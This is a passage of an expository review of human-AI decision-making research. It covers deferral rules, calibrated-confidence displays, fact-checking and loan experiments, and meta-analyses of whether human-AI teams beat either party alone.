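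Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the display can misinform the user, and say that their methods aren't yet suitable for practical use. They defend the idea by comparing the altered number to a nudge. People have poor intuitions about probability, so someone who sees an accurate 70% may not grasp how much weight to give it.

This defence works only for people who under-respond by about the amount the designer assumes. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study gave the AI's log-odds a weight of 0.26 under the Grether rule. To make such a radiologist respond to a 90% assessment as a Bayesian would, the display would have to show about 99.98%. A colleague who took that number at face value would be almost certain of a diagnosis that is wrong one time in ten. The exaggeration also wouldn't correct correlation neglect, and could worsen it by giving more weight to evidence the radiologist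 has already counted.

Exaggeration can be especially harmful when the threshold for acting is far from 50%. With α and β both set to 1, a 10% chance of cancer would appear as about 4%. A doctor who considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as a needless recall would recall patients whose chance of cancer is above 4.8%, so she would wrongly send this patient home. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a designer can choose α and β to suit the costs of the errors. But the displayed number would be wrong for anyone who used it for a different decision, such as how urgently to arrange a test.

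The benefit may also fade as people learn. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people's responses stay the same over time. Their participants answered only 32 questions and never found out which of the AI's answers were wrong. People who do find out can learn when to trust an AI, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' 150-round experiment did. If 100 predictions are marked 96% but the true confidence is 90%, a user would expect about four errors and there would be about ten.

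The effect would therefore probably last longest where users rarely learn the right answer, and those users would also be the least able to discover that the display was misleading them. If users noticed and started to discount the numbers, the designer would have to exaggerate further to get the same response. Eventually nearly every prediction would look certain, and users could no longer tell from the display which ones deserved more trust.

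## Dividing cases between the person and the AI

A designer who is allowed to automate some cases needs a rule for which cases the AI decides and which go to the person.

The best rule compares expected costs, case by case. A case should go to the person when

expected cost of the person's errors + cost of the person's time < expected cost of the AI's errors

Suppose a calibrated AI is 92% confident in its answer, and people are right on 95% of similar cases but take two minutes over each. If a mistake is as bad as losing 50 minutes of the person's time, the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 + 2, or 4.5 minutes, if the person decides and 0.08 × 50, or 4 minutes, if the AI does. The AI should decide, although the person is more accurate. If a mistake is as bad as losing 100 minutes, the expected loss is 7 minutes for the person and 8 for the AI, so the person should decide.

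Deciding who should handle a case means comparing the AI's confidence with how often people get such cases right. An AI that is 60% confident should still keep a case if people get such cases right only 55% of the time.

### Learning to defer

Researchers call the task of learning this rule from data "learning to defer". Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train an AI that either answers or passes the case to a person. As before, m(x) is the AI's answer, h(x) is the person's and y is the truth. The deferral rule r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the AI decides. Training looks for the m and r with the lowest average value of

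(1 − r(x)) × ℓ( m(x), y ) + r(x) × ( ℓ( h(x), y ) + c )

where c is an optional cost of asking the person. The objective has no response function, because the person never sees the AI's answer. If c is zero and all errors are equally bad, the best rule defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right.

The rule has to assign each case before the person looks at it, so it can't use anything that only the person knows. It can only use past decisions to estimate which kinds of case the person tends to get right.

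Ordinary training methods can't optimise this objective directly because r jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag avoid this problem by treating "defer" as one more answer the AI can give. Training rewards the correct answer on every past case, and also rewards "defer" on cases that the person got right. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method finds the best rule.

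In Wilder and colleagues' version, which also subtracts c for each consultation, the system can combine the person's answer with its own. One of their methods estimates in advance how much the person's answer would improve the decision. Suppose a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the person is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the AI. If the AI is 90% sure that a case is positive and the person calls it negative, the case is still 69% likely to be positive. Asking can't change the decision, so it isn't worthwhile if c is above 0. If the AI is only 70% sure, the best decision is to follow the person's answer. This raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, so asking is worthwhile if c is below 0.1.

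### Training the AI and the rule together

A simpler approach is to train the AI for accuracy, estimate separately how often the person is right, and give each case to whichever is more reliable. But this doesn't train the AI to do better where people do badly. Joint training does, as the invented example below illustrates. Half the cases are easy for people and half are hard. The figures are expected costs per case, as a percentage of the cost of one mistake. The person gets 4% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones wrong, and their time adds 2 percentage points to the expected cost of each case.

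| | Person | AI trained for accuracy | AI trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 6% | 8% | 25% |
| Hard cases | 32% | 20% | 10% |
| Average if one party decides everything | 19% | 14% | 17.5% |
| Average if the person takes the easy cases and the AI the hard ones | – | 13% | 8% |

Like AI B in the first worked example, the jointly trained AI is worse alone but better in the team. The team advantage depends on the person's time adding only 2% per case. If it added 14%, the AI trained for accuracy could decide every case alone at the same average cost as the jointly trained AI and the person together.

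Mozannar and Sontag tested joint training on simulated data with two groups of cases. A simulated expert classified one group well, and the AI couldn't fit both because it could only draw a linear boundary. Joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average when the researchers fitted the AI's answers solely to cases the expert got wrong. With the other settings they tried, it only matched separate training. On photographs of ten kinds of object, again with simulated experts, the average gain was about one point, though it was nearly eight points in a test with only 2,000 training images.

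Wilder and colleagues found a similar pattern with real human answers. On a galaxy classification task, joint training cut the total penalty for errors and consultations by 21% to 73% with their simplest model, depending on the penalty set for each consultation. The average cut was about 9% with larger models of the same type, because a model that can learn the whole task well gains less from specialising.

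On the cancer slides, joint training made the AI more accurate where pathologists made most of their errors. A tenth of the slides accounted for 68% of the pathologists' errors. The separately trained AI was wrong on 29% of these slides and the jointly trained one on none, but the jointly trained AI made more errors on a group of slides that pathologists almost always got right. The improvement is also small in absolute terms. A tenth of 127 slides is only about 13, so it amounts to roughly four slides, and the total cost fell by only 2%.

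Dividing cases can also widen gaps between groups of people. Mozannar and Sontag measured how often a system wrongly flagged tweets as hateful or offensive. The rate was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets when the AI decided alone, and 3 points higher when a simulated expert did. When the researchers used separately trained models to divide the tweets between the AI and the expert, the gap was 45 points, which testing each of them separately would not have revealed.

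An early medical example is CoDoC, which defers some diagnoses from an AI to clinicians and was published by Dvijotham and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. AI triage in breast screening applies a similar idea. Later papers extend learning to defer to cover several experts and a limited budget (*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, 2025), experts who vary (*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, 2026), and advice that depends on the expert (*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, 2026).

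### Google DeepMind's fact-verification study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple division of cases on a realistic task. People and an AI judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The researchers treated the majority view of three raters with special training in fact verification as the truth. The other raters came from Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, and had no particular skill at checking facts.

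The AI broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence, which was fairly well calibrated.

They then accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of the human raters otherwise.

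| Who decides | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who have seen its evidence | 91.3% |

The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI's accuracy. The division worked because people did better than the AI where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences at or below the threshold, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. In their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues also favour automating the cases where the AI is confident.

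The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they tested it, so 89.3% may be slightly too high, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. The accuracy figures don't account for the human time required. People gave about 5.5 ratings per sentence at about 25 ratings an hour, so the 280 sentences took roughly 60 hours. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI produced about 30 more correct answers than the AI alone, which works out to about two hours of human work for each. That may be worthwhile for a safety evaluation but not for routine checking.

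Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
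| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence, and did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences the AI got wrong. Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent this. Showing only search results and evidence was the one form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. A quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who saw the AI argue both sides did not over-rely on it, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, perhaps because they had so much to read.

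The final row of the first table, 91.3%, probably overstates the benefit of showing evidence. Its raters could include people who had taken part in earlier experiments, so some had more practice than the unassisted raters behind the 89.3%. In a later round, with practised raters in both groups, dividing the cases reached 90.3% when raters were unassisted and 90.5% when they saw evidence. By then, showing raters the AI's full output and confidence reduced their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

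Dividing the cases still helped after this improvement in the raters. It might not help after a similar improvement in the AI, which the researchers built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. Ordinary raters would beat a better AI on fewer sentences, and a designer would have to identify those sentences again.

### Why confidence alone is not enough

Following whichever party is more confident, without using human data, can be less accurate than relying on either party alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a limit on any fixed rule that turns the parties' calibrated probabilities for a yes-or-no question into an answer. Such a rule can be at least as accurate as the worse party on every set of cases only if it always follows the same party, except when another party is completely certain.

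The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee for averaging the probabilities or following the more confident party. Here is an example with 200 cases in which both rules fail:

| Person's probability | AI's probability | Cases | Positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, 90 of the 100 cases to which the person gives a 90% probability are positive. Each party alone is right on 150 cases, or 75%. But when the person and the AI disagree, both rules predict "positive" and are always wrong, so each rule gets only 140 cases right, or 70%. This can happen because calibration describes how reliable the person's 90% is on average, and it can be much less reliable in the cases where the AI gives 40%.

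A designer with records of both parties' answers and the truth would notice that every case they disagree on is negative. Answering "negative" whenever they disagree gets 160 cases right, or 80%. Complementarity is therefore still possible under the theorem, but calibration alone can't guarantee it. Jain and colleagues' threshold doesn't guarantee it either. The threshold worked because people were better than the AI on the sentences below it, which the researchers could confirm only by collecting human ratings.

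Peng and colleagues identify one safe form of collaboration, in which one party decides and the other overrules only when 100% certain. Their result covers yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. If the parties instead give probabilities scored by squared error, averaging the two never does worse than the worse party.

### When the person chooses what to hand over

In Greenwood and colleagues' setting, the person decides which cases the AI gets, but has to make the same choice for all cases that look alike to them. For example, a driver who doesn't know which roads have a rough surface might hand every motorway journey over to the car. The designer has to choose which of these groups of cases the AI should handle well.

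The number of choices grows very quickly. If the person distinguishes cases by ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 groups, and the number of possible combinations of groups has 309 digits. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best AI is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large version of the problem in a reasonable time. But they give efficient methods for some situations, such as when the person or the AI sees only a few features.

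A designer can also release an AI, see which cases people hand over to it, retrain it on those cases and repeat. This process settles on a design that further rounds don't improve. The result may not be the best possible design, but the process often performed well in Greenwood and colleagues' simulations.

### Keeping the division up to date

Learning to defer requires human decisions on every kind of case, including those the AI will end up handling. With 100 past decisions on one kind of case, a person who is truly right 90% of the time could easily score from 84% to 96%. That range is too wide to tell whether the person is better than an AI that is right 87% of the time.

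Mozannar and Sontag tried to reduce the number of human answers needed. They had human answers for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000, so they trained a model on the first set to predict where people would err in the second. Dividing cases this way gave the right answer on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.2% for a simulated typical person. The method works only if the cases with human answers resemble the rest.

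Once the division is in use, people stop deciding the automated cases, so the designer no longer learns how accurately they would decide them. That accuracy can change. Between Jain and colleagues' first and last rounds, unassisted raters' individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Sending people a small random sample of the automated cases would reveal such changes, but would take up some of their time.

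Dividing cases this way can change how people behave, because they now see only the cases the AI finds hard. A clinician who receives only suspicious scans might become more willing to recall patients, as the radiologists reading Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' cancer-heavy set seemed to be. Hard cases also take longer, so a value of c based on the usual mix will probably be too low. A day without easy cases may also be more tiring.

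Jain and colleagues' 89.3% comes from raters who saw all the sentences, easy and hard. The raters behind the 91.3% saw only the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, but they also had its evidence and, in some cases, more practice, so the study can't isolate the effect of receiving only hard cases. To measure that effect, a designer would have to give some people only hard cases and others the usual mix, then compare their decisions on the same hard cases.

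## A fact-checking system designed from measured human responses

A designer can combine automation and advice in too many ways to test them all, and people may react differently to each. The system might automate every case on which the AI is over 70% confident, or only those over 90%. For the rest, it might show people the AI's exact assessment, a rounded version or nothing. In their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues measured people's accuracy under one design, used the results to predict how well four others would work, and then tested all five. The 21 August 2026 version of the paper also estimates what would happen with a newer AI.

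### One curve for human accuracy

The method relies on a function V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI assessment of x. If people who see an assessment of 50% get 62% of those cases right, V(0.5) is 0.62. Overconfidence, distrust of the AI and loss of effort all affect V(x), but the designer doesn't have to separate their effects.

To predict other designs from this curve, the researchers assume that people's accuracy depends on the advice only through x. Under this assumption, the wording doesn't matter, so "likely true" would work as well as "81%" if 81% of the statements with that label are true. The spread of assessments behind x doesn't matter either. People who learn that the AI gave 70% would do as well as people who learn only that it gave either 50% or 90%, with equal probability.

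The assumption holds if people weigh all the evidence correctly and their own evidence is independent of the AI's among cases with the same true answer. If the evidence is independent in this way, the assumption also holds for people who follow the Grether rule with the wrong weights. It can still hold when there is effort crowd-out, as long as x alone determines how much people reduce their effort.

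It usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence. Suppose both have exactly the same evidence. If the person learns that the AI gave 50%, their own evidence must also point to 50%, so they are right half the time. If they learn only that the AI gave either 0% or 100%, with equal chances, x is still 50%, but their own evidence shows them which one the AI gave, so they are always right.

### From the curve to a design

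The accuracy of automation at assessment x is max{x, 1 − x}, the larger of the two, so a designer who wants the highest accuracy should

automate if V(x) < max{x, 1 − x}, and otherwise delegate

Someone who combined all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, because they could see its assessment and follow it. The rule would therefore never automate anything for them. Automation can save anyone time, but it improves accuracy only if people make poor use of the evidence.

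The designer must also decide whether to show the exact assessment on delegated cases. This depends on whether V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. If V is convex, merging different assessments into their average never helps, so the designer should show each one. Suppose the AI gives half of the delegated cases 24% and the other half 81%. In the study's first stage, people were right about 73% of the time at 24% and 79% at 81%, for an average of 76%. If the designer says only that 52.5% of the cases are positive, accuracy drops to about 63%.

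Strong effort crowd-out can reverse this. Suppose people who see 50% check carefully and are right 85% of the time, while people who see 20% or 80% just follow the AI and are right 80% of the time. If half the cases are at 20% and half at 80%, the designer should tell people only that half the cases are positive. They will then check every case carefully, and accuracy will rise from 80% to 85%.

### Stage 1: measuring the curve

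In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements, for a total of 45,030 judgements. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia pages and other annotators checked. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw the AI assessment and a link to a Google search, gave a probability on a slider, and then learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and their chance of winning another $20 rose with their accuracy.

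The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probabilities it assigned to those two words. They calibrated the resulting scores by sorting them into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%. But which did better depended on the AI's assessment. When the assessment was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right only half the time. The AI alone was more accurate when the assessment was below 33% or above 69%, as it was for over half of the statements.

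The estimated curve was roughly convex, and a statistical test found no evidence that it wasn't. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it 100% likely to be true than when it rated it 50% likely, but this drop in effort was too small to make hiding the assessment worthwhile. The best policy was therefore to automate decisions below 33% and above 69%, and to show people the full assessment in between. If automation isn't allowed, the best policy is to show the full assessment for every statement.

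### Stage 2: testing the designs

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, committed to a list of policies before the second stage, so they couldn't pick policies to suit the results. In September 2024, they assigned each of 2,000 new participants eight statements under each of five policies, in random order.

Under one policy, the system automated the cases where it was confident, and people learned only that 57% of the remaining statements were true. Because people had less information, the system automated slightly more cases, leaving only statements it assessed as about 40% to 67% likely to be true. Another policy used a three-level signal, like a traffic light. It divided the assessments at 40% and 68% and showed people the average for the statement's group, which was 24%, 57% or 81%.

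| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the assessment on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automate confident cases, show only the average on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide all cases with the full assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide all cases with the three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
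| People decide all cases without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| AI decides all cases | – | 73.3% | None |

The times are averages over all statements, including automated ones, which took people no time. For the automated statements, the researchers calculated accuracy from the AI's calibrated assessments.

When people made every decision, seeing the AI's assessment raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, but they were still a point less accurate than the AI alone. Only the policies with automation achieved complementarity. The best one was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and took less than half as much human time as showing people every assessment. It used about 20 minutes of human time for each correct answer it added to the AI's total, compared with about two hours in Jain and colleagues' study.

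Showing the assessment on the delegated statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V is nearly flat in the middle of the range, so people do about equally well whether they see 45%, 55% or just the average. Nearly all the benefit came from deciding which statements to send to people. The three-level signal worked as well as the exact assessment, which suggests a simple display loses little.

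The test was demanding because several policies showed people a different number than they would have seen in the first stage. For example, a statement that the AI rated at 95% appeared as 81% under the three-level signal. The curve predicted 73% accuracy on the lowest level and 79% on the highest, and people achieved 73% and 78%. Earlier methods for dividing cases assume that people will be as accurate on each statement as they were without AI. With that assumption, the researchers would have predicted 61% and 74%.

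The same difference affects which cases to automate. Suppose a system automates only statements that the AI rates above 58%, and people judge the rest without seeing the AI's assessment. Those remaining statements are false more often than usual, and people who know this can adjust. The curve predicts that they will get 65.3% of them right, while the earlier approach predicts 61.2%. The researchers did not test this policy.

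### Where the predictions missed

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results, but together they were further off than chance would readily explain (p = 0.01). Two policies account for most of the error.

People who saw every assessment did 1.2 points worse in the second stage than in the first. The policy was the same in both stages, so this drop isn't evidence against the assumption that only x matters. Participants were also slightly quicker in the second stage, perhaps because they judged more statements or kept switching between policies. A designer should expect at least this much variation when repeating a measurement with new people.

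The other error does count against the assumption. People without AI did 1.6 points better than predicted. The method treated them as if every statement had an assessment of 65%, the overall share of true statements. But people also seem to have found statements slightly easier when the AI was confident about them, even when they couldn't see its assessment. Together, the two errors made the method overestimate the gain from showing AI advice to people who decide every case. The predicted gain was about 6 points, but the measured gain was about 3.5.

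The error would probably be larger in a task where people and the AI share more evidence. If their evidence had overlapped completely here, people without AI would have been right 73.5% of the time, about 6 points above the original prediction. A designer can check for overlap by having people judge some cases without AI, then testing whether they do better when the AI is confident. In this study, the overlap didn't change the recommended policy, because people still did better with the assessment than without it.

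### Overconfidence and exaggerated advice

Participants' own probability estimates help explain why they did worse than the AI when it was confident. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

The main cause was people's overconfidence in their own evidence rather than distrust of the AI. The study's Grether weights also suggest this. The researchers separated the two causes by using the judgements people made without AI to estimate how good their own evidence was. They didn't pre-register this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

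They also estimated the highest accuracy a formula could reach using both the AI assessment and the probability a person gave after seeing it. This was 75.3%, about two points higher than people's own accuracy, so at least 7.7% of their mistakes came from combining the evidence badly. But the best policy reached 74.9%, so asking people for their probabilities and feeding them back to the system would improve accuracy very little.

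Another response to overconfidence is to exaggerate the AI's confidence, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this without automating any cases. The best exaggeration would show 100% for any assessment of 75% or more, and 0% for any assessment of 32% or less. If people believed these numbers, their accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they had learned what the numbers meant, it would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unaltered assessments, because they could no longer tell 75% from 99%.

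### Applying the curve to a newer model

If V(x) stays the same when the AI changes, a designer can predict the effect of a better AI without running another experiment, because the new AI only changes how often each assessment occurs. The researchers made this prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, using a random sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o as in the experiment | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
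|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides all cases | 73.3% | 80.4% | 86.4% |
| People decide all cases with the full assessment | 74.1% | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Best policy with automation | 75.7% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases delegated under the best policy | 45.5% | 14.2% | 13.9% |

With web search, Sol is uncertain less often, but the best policy still sends about one statement in seven to people. That policy is less than half a percentage point more accurate than Sol alone, because most of the delegated statements have assessments near 33% or 69%, where people and automation are about equally accurate. If people had to make every decision, accuracy would be more than three percentage points lower than with Sol alone.

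These figures combine Sol's assessments with people's responses to GPT-4o in 2024. Nobody has tested how people would respond to Sol. The projection may overestimate people's accuracy, since GPT-4o couldn't search the web and the participants could. When Sol has already searched and remains unsure, people searching the same pages may find little to add, and their accuracy when Sol's assessment is 50% could be well below 62%.

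Errors in the database also affect the results. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol with web search disagreed with the FEVEROUS label. In 12 of them, the label was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. If that proportion held for all its apparent errors, Sol would be wrong on about 5% of statements instead of 14%, though 20 is too small a sample for a reliable estimate. Bad labels also lower Sol's calibrated confidence, so the rule may delegate some statements that Sol had judged correctly.

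The way the researchers obtained the assessments may also have put Sol at a disadvantage. They couldn't easily get word probabilities from it, so they asked it to state a probability, and it often seemed to give a round number. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 67.5% when they asked it the same way. On the other hand, Sol could in principle have found the FEVEROUS answers online, although the researchers think its many apparent errors make this less likely.

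### Other goals, other displays

The same method works for other goals if the designer replaces the chance of a correct classification with another measure. Agarwal and colleagues tried two alternatives using the data from the first stage.

One goal was to make people's stated probabilities as close to the truth as possible. This matters if someone will use the probabilities later, for example to decide which claims to investigate first. The curve for this goal was also convex, so the designer should show the full assessment. In the second stage, people's probabilities were on average 0.37 away from the truth without AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.34 away with either the full assessment or the three-level signal.

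The other goal was to get people to agree with the AI as often as possible. The curve for this goal wasn't convex, and the best display used only two messages, one for all assessments up to 52% and one for all those from 53%. Someone who sees 55% may well go with their own opinion, but they are more likely to agree if they learn only that the statement belongs to a group in which most statements are true.

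Maximising agreement with the AI would have been a mistake in this task, because people's own evidence is most useful when the AI assessment is close to 50%, and a two-way signal discourages them from using that evidence. But if people know nothing that the AI doesn't, they should always follow the AI, and a display that increases agreement also increases accuracy.

### When a two-way signal works better

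Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, studied this situation with 149 loan specialists in the United States. The specialists reviewed real applications from the lender Home Credit and approved the applicants they expected to repay on time. They earned 10 cents for each correct approval or rejection. An AI trained on past applications produced a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of repayment. The AI had access to everything the specialists saw, and their opinions didn't improve on its predictions.

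Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions. In three of the conditions, the specialist learned only whether the score was above or below a threshold.

| What specialists saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and full score | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 67% |
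| AI alone | 82% |

The signal at 50 was about four points better than the full score and six points better than no AI. The advantage over the full score fell to 2.9 points when the researchers adjusted for differences between applications, but remained statistically significant. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with this signal than with the full score. The other two signals had the same yes-or-no format and did no better than the full score, so the simpler format alone doesn't explain the gain.

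People who combine information badly can make better decisions when they are given less of it. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 35% chance of repaying, the AI gives 55%, and the specialist wrongly averages the two. She gets 45% and rejects an application she should have approved. If she learns only that the AI's score is above 50% and that such applicants repay 75% of the time, her average is 55% and she approves. This two-way signal can also do harm. If she thinks another applicant has a 20% chance and the AI gives 95%, the full score would bring her to 57.5% and she would approve, but the two-way signal brings her only to 47.5% and she rejects. Whether the signal does more good than harm depends on how often each kind of case occurs, so a designer has to test it.

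Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, under certain conditions, the best threshold is close to the point where the AI alone would change its decision. With the two kinds of error weighted equally, that point was 50.

The loan and fact-checking studies don't really contradict each other. The fact-checkers had useful evidence that GPT-4o lacked, while the loan specialists had none that their AI lacked. The specialists' information also overlapped with the AI's, which violates the assumption that only x matters, so a designer couldn't safely use V(x) to predict the effect of a two-way signal in the loan setting. The difference in what people knew beyond what the AI knew is a plausible but unproven explanation for the results, because neither study varied it and the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and displays.

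The studies also differ on how much it would help to tailor the design to each person. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict from their model that choosing a threshold for each specialist would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that separate policies for stronger and weaker fact-checkers would add at most half a point. Letting people choose their own display may not help much. At the end of the loan experiment, 69 specialists asked for the full score, 45 for a two-way signal and 35 for no AI. The thresholds they preferred tended to be above 50.

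## Measuring whether the joint decision is better

The fact-checking and loan experiments compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, and with the AI alone. Few studies make both comparisons. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report in *AutoAnalysis* that only 54 of 451 experiments on people working with generative AI also measured the AI alone. The others can show that the AI helped people, but not that people improved on what the AI did alone.

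### What a sound test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI improves its radiologists' decisions. It could randomly assign each scan to a radiologist who sees the AI's output or to one who doesn't, and also score the AI's output on every scan. This measures the radiologists alone, the AI alone and the two together on comparable cases. If radiologists instead chose when to consult the AI, they would probably do so on difficult scans, and their assisted decisions could look worse than their unaided ones even if the AI helped.

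A hospital with few radiologists could have each of them work first without the AI and then with it, but any improvement might come from practice or from a second look at the same scan. Randomising the order helps, although radiologists may still use what they learned from the AI when they work without it. Giving some radiologists the AI throughout and others none avoids this, but requires more radiologists because individuals differ so much.

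The test should use the metric chosen for deployment and involve the people who will make the decisions at work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants, so an online trial with crowdworkers may not show how much professionals would gain.

Small improvements are hard to detect. If an AI raises accuracy from 75% to 77%, a trial needs about 7,200 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It needs more if each person makes many of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

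If the law requires a person to decide, the assisted radiologists only have to beat unaided ones. They also have to beat the AI alone if the hospital could let it decide, and doing both is called complementarity. This test is slightly too strict when researchers pick the better baseline after seeing the results. If the radiologists and the AI are equally accurate, one will score higher by chance, and the team then has to beat that higher score.

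### Average results across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the combination.

The experiments used different metrics, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

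| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

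AI advice usually helped people, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The comparisons covered decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, so the average gain in those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference in average results between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

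The result depended even more on whether the people or the AI were stronger alone. In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews and reached 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation is that the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Someone who is better than the AI can match the baseline by ignoring the AI, while someone who is worse has to follow it nearly every time. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show how much each explanation contributes.

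The averages are weak evidence about carefully designed teams, because only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average effect in those three was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were also older, non-generative ones. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same researchers, covers generative AI and draws on an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. That shortfall fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed outlying experiments. Teams that divided the work did better against both baselines, although the researchers warn that such associations don't establish causes.

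AI agents did almost all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second model, from a different developer, checked further samples. The second model agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted figures it checked. Both models could still make the same mistakes. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the AIs in it are probably well behind today's best.

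### An inventory experiment with a language model

An experiment on ordering stock did find complementarity, although its "human-only" participants had help from software. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom decided how much of three products to order, using sales data from the clothing retailer H&M. The score was the profit after the cost of holding unsold stock, divided by the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over.

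A standard formula estimated demand from past sales and recommended an order. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, received this recommendation, the date and a product description, and could change the order.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that received the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
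| Person who saw both the formula's and the model's recommendations | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

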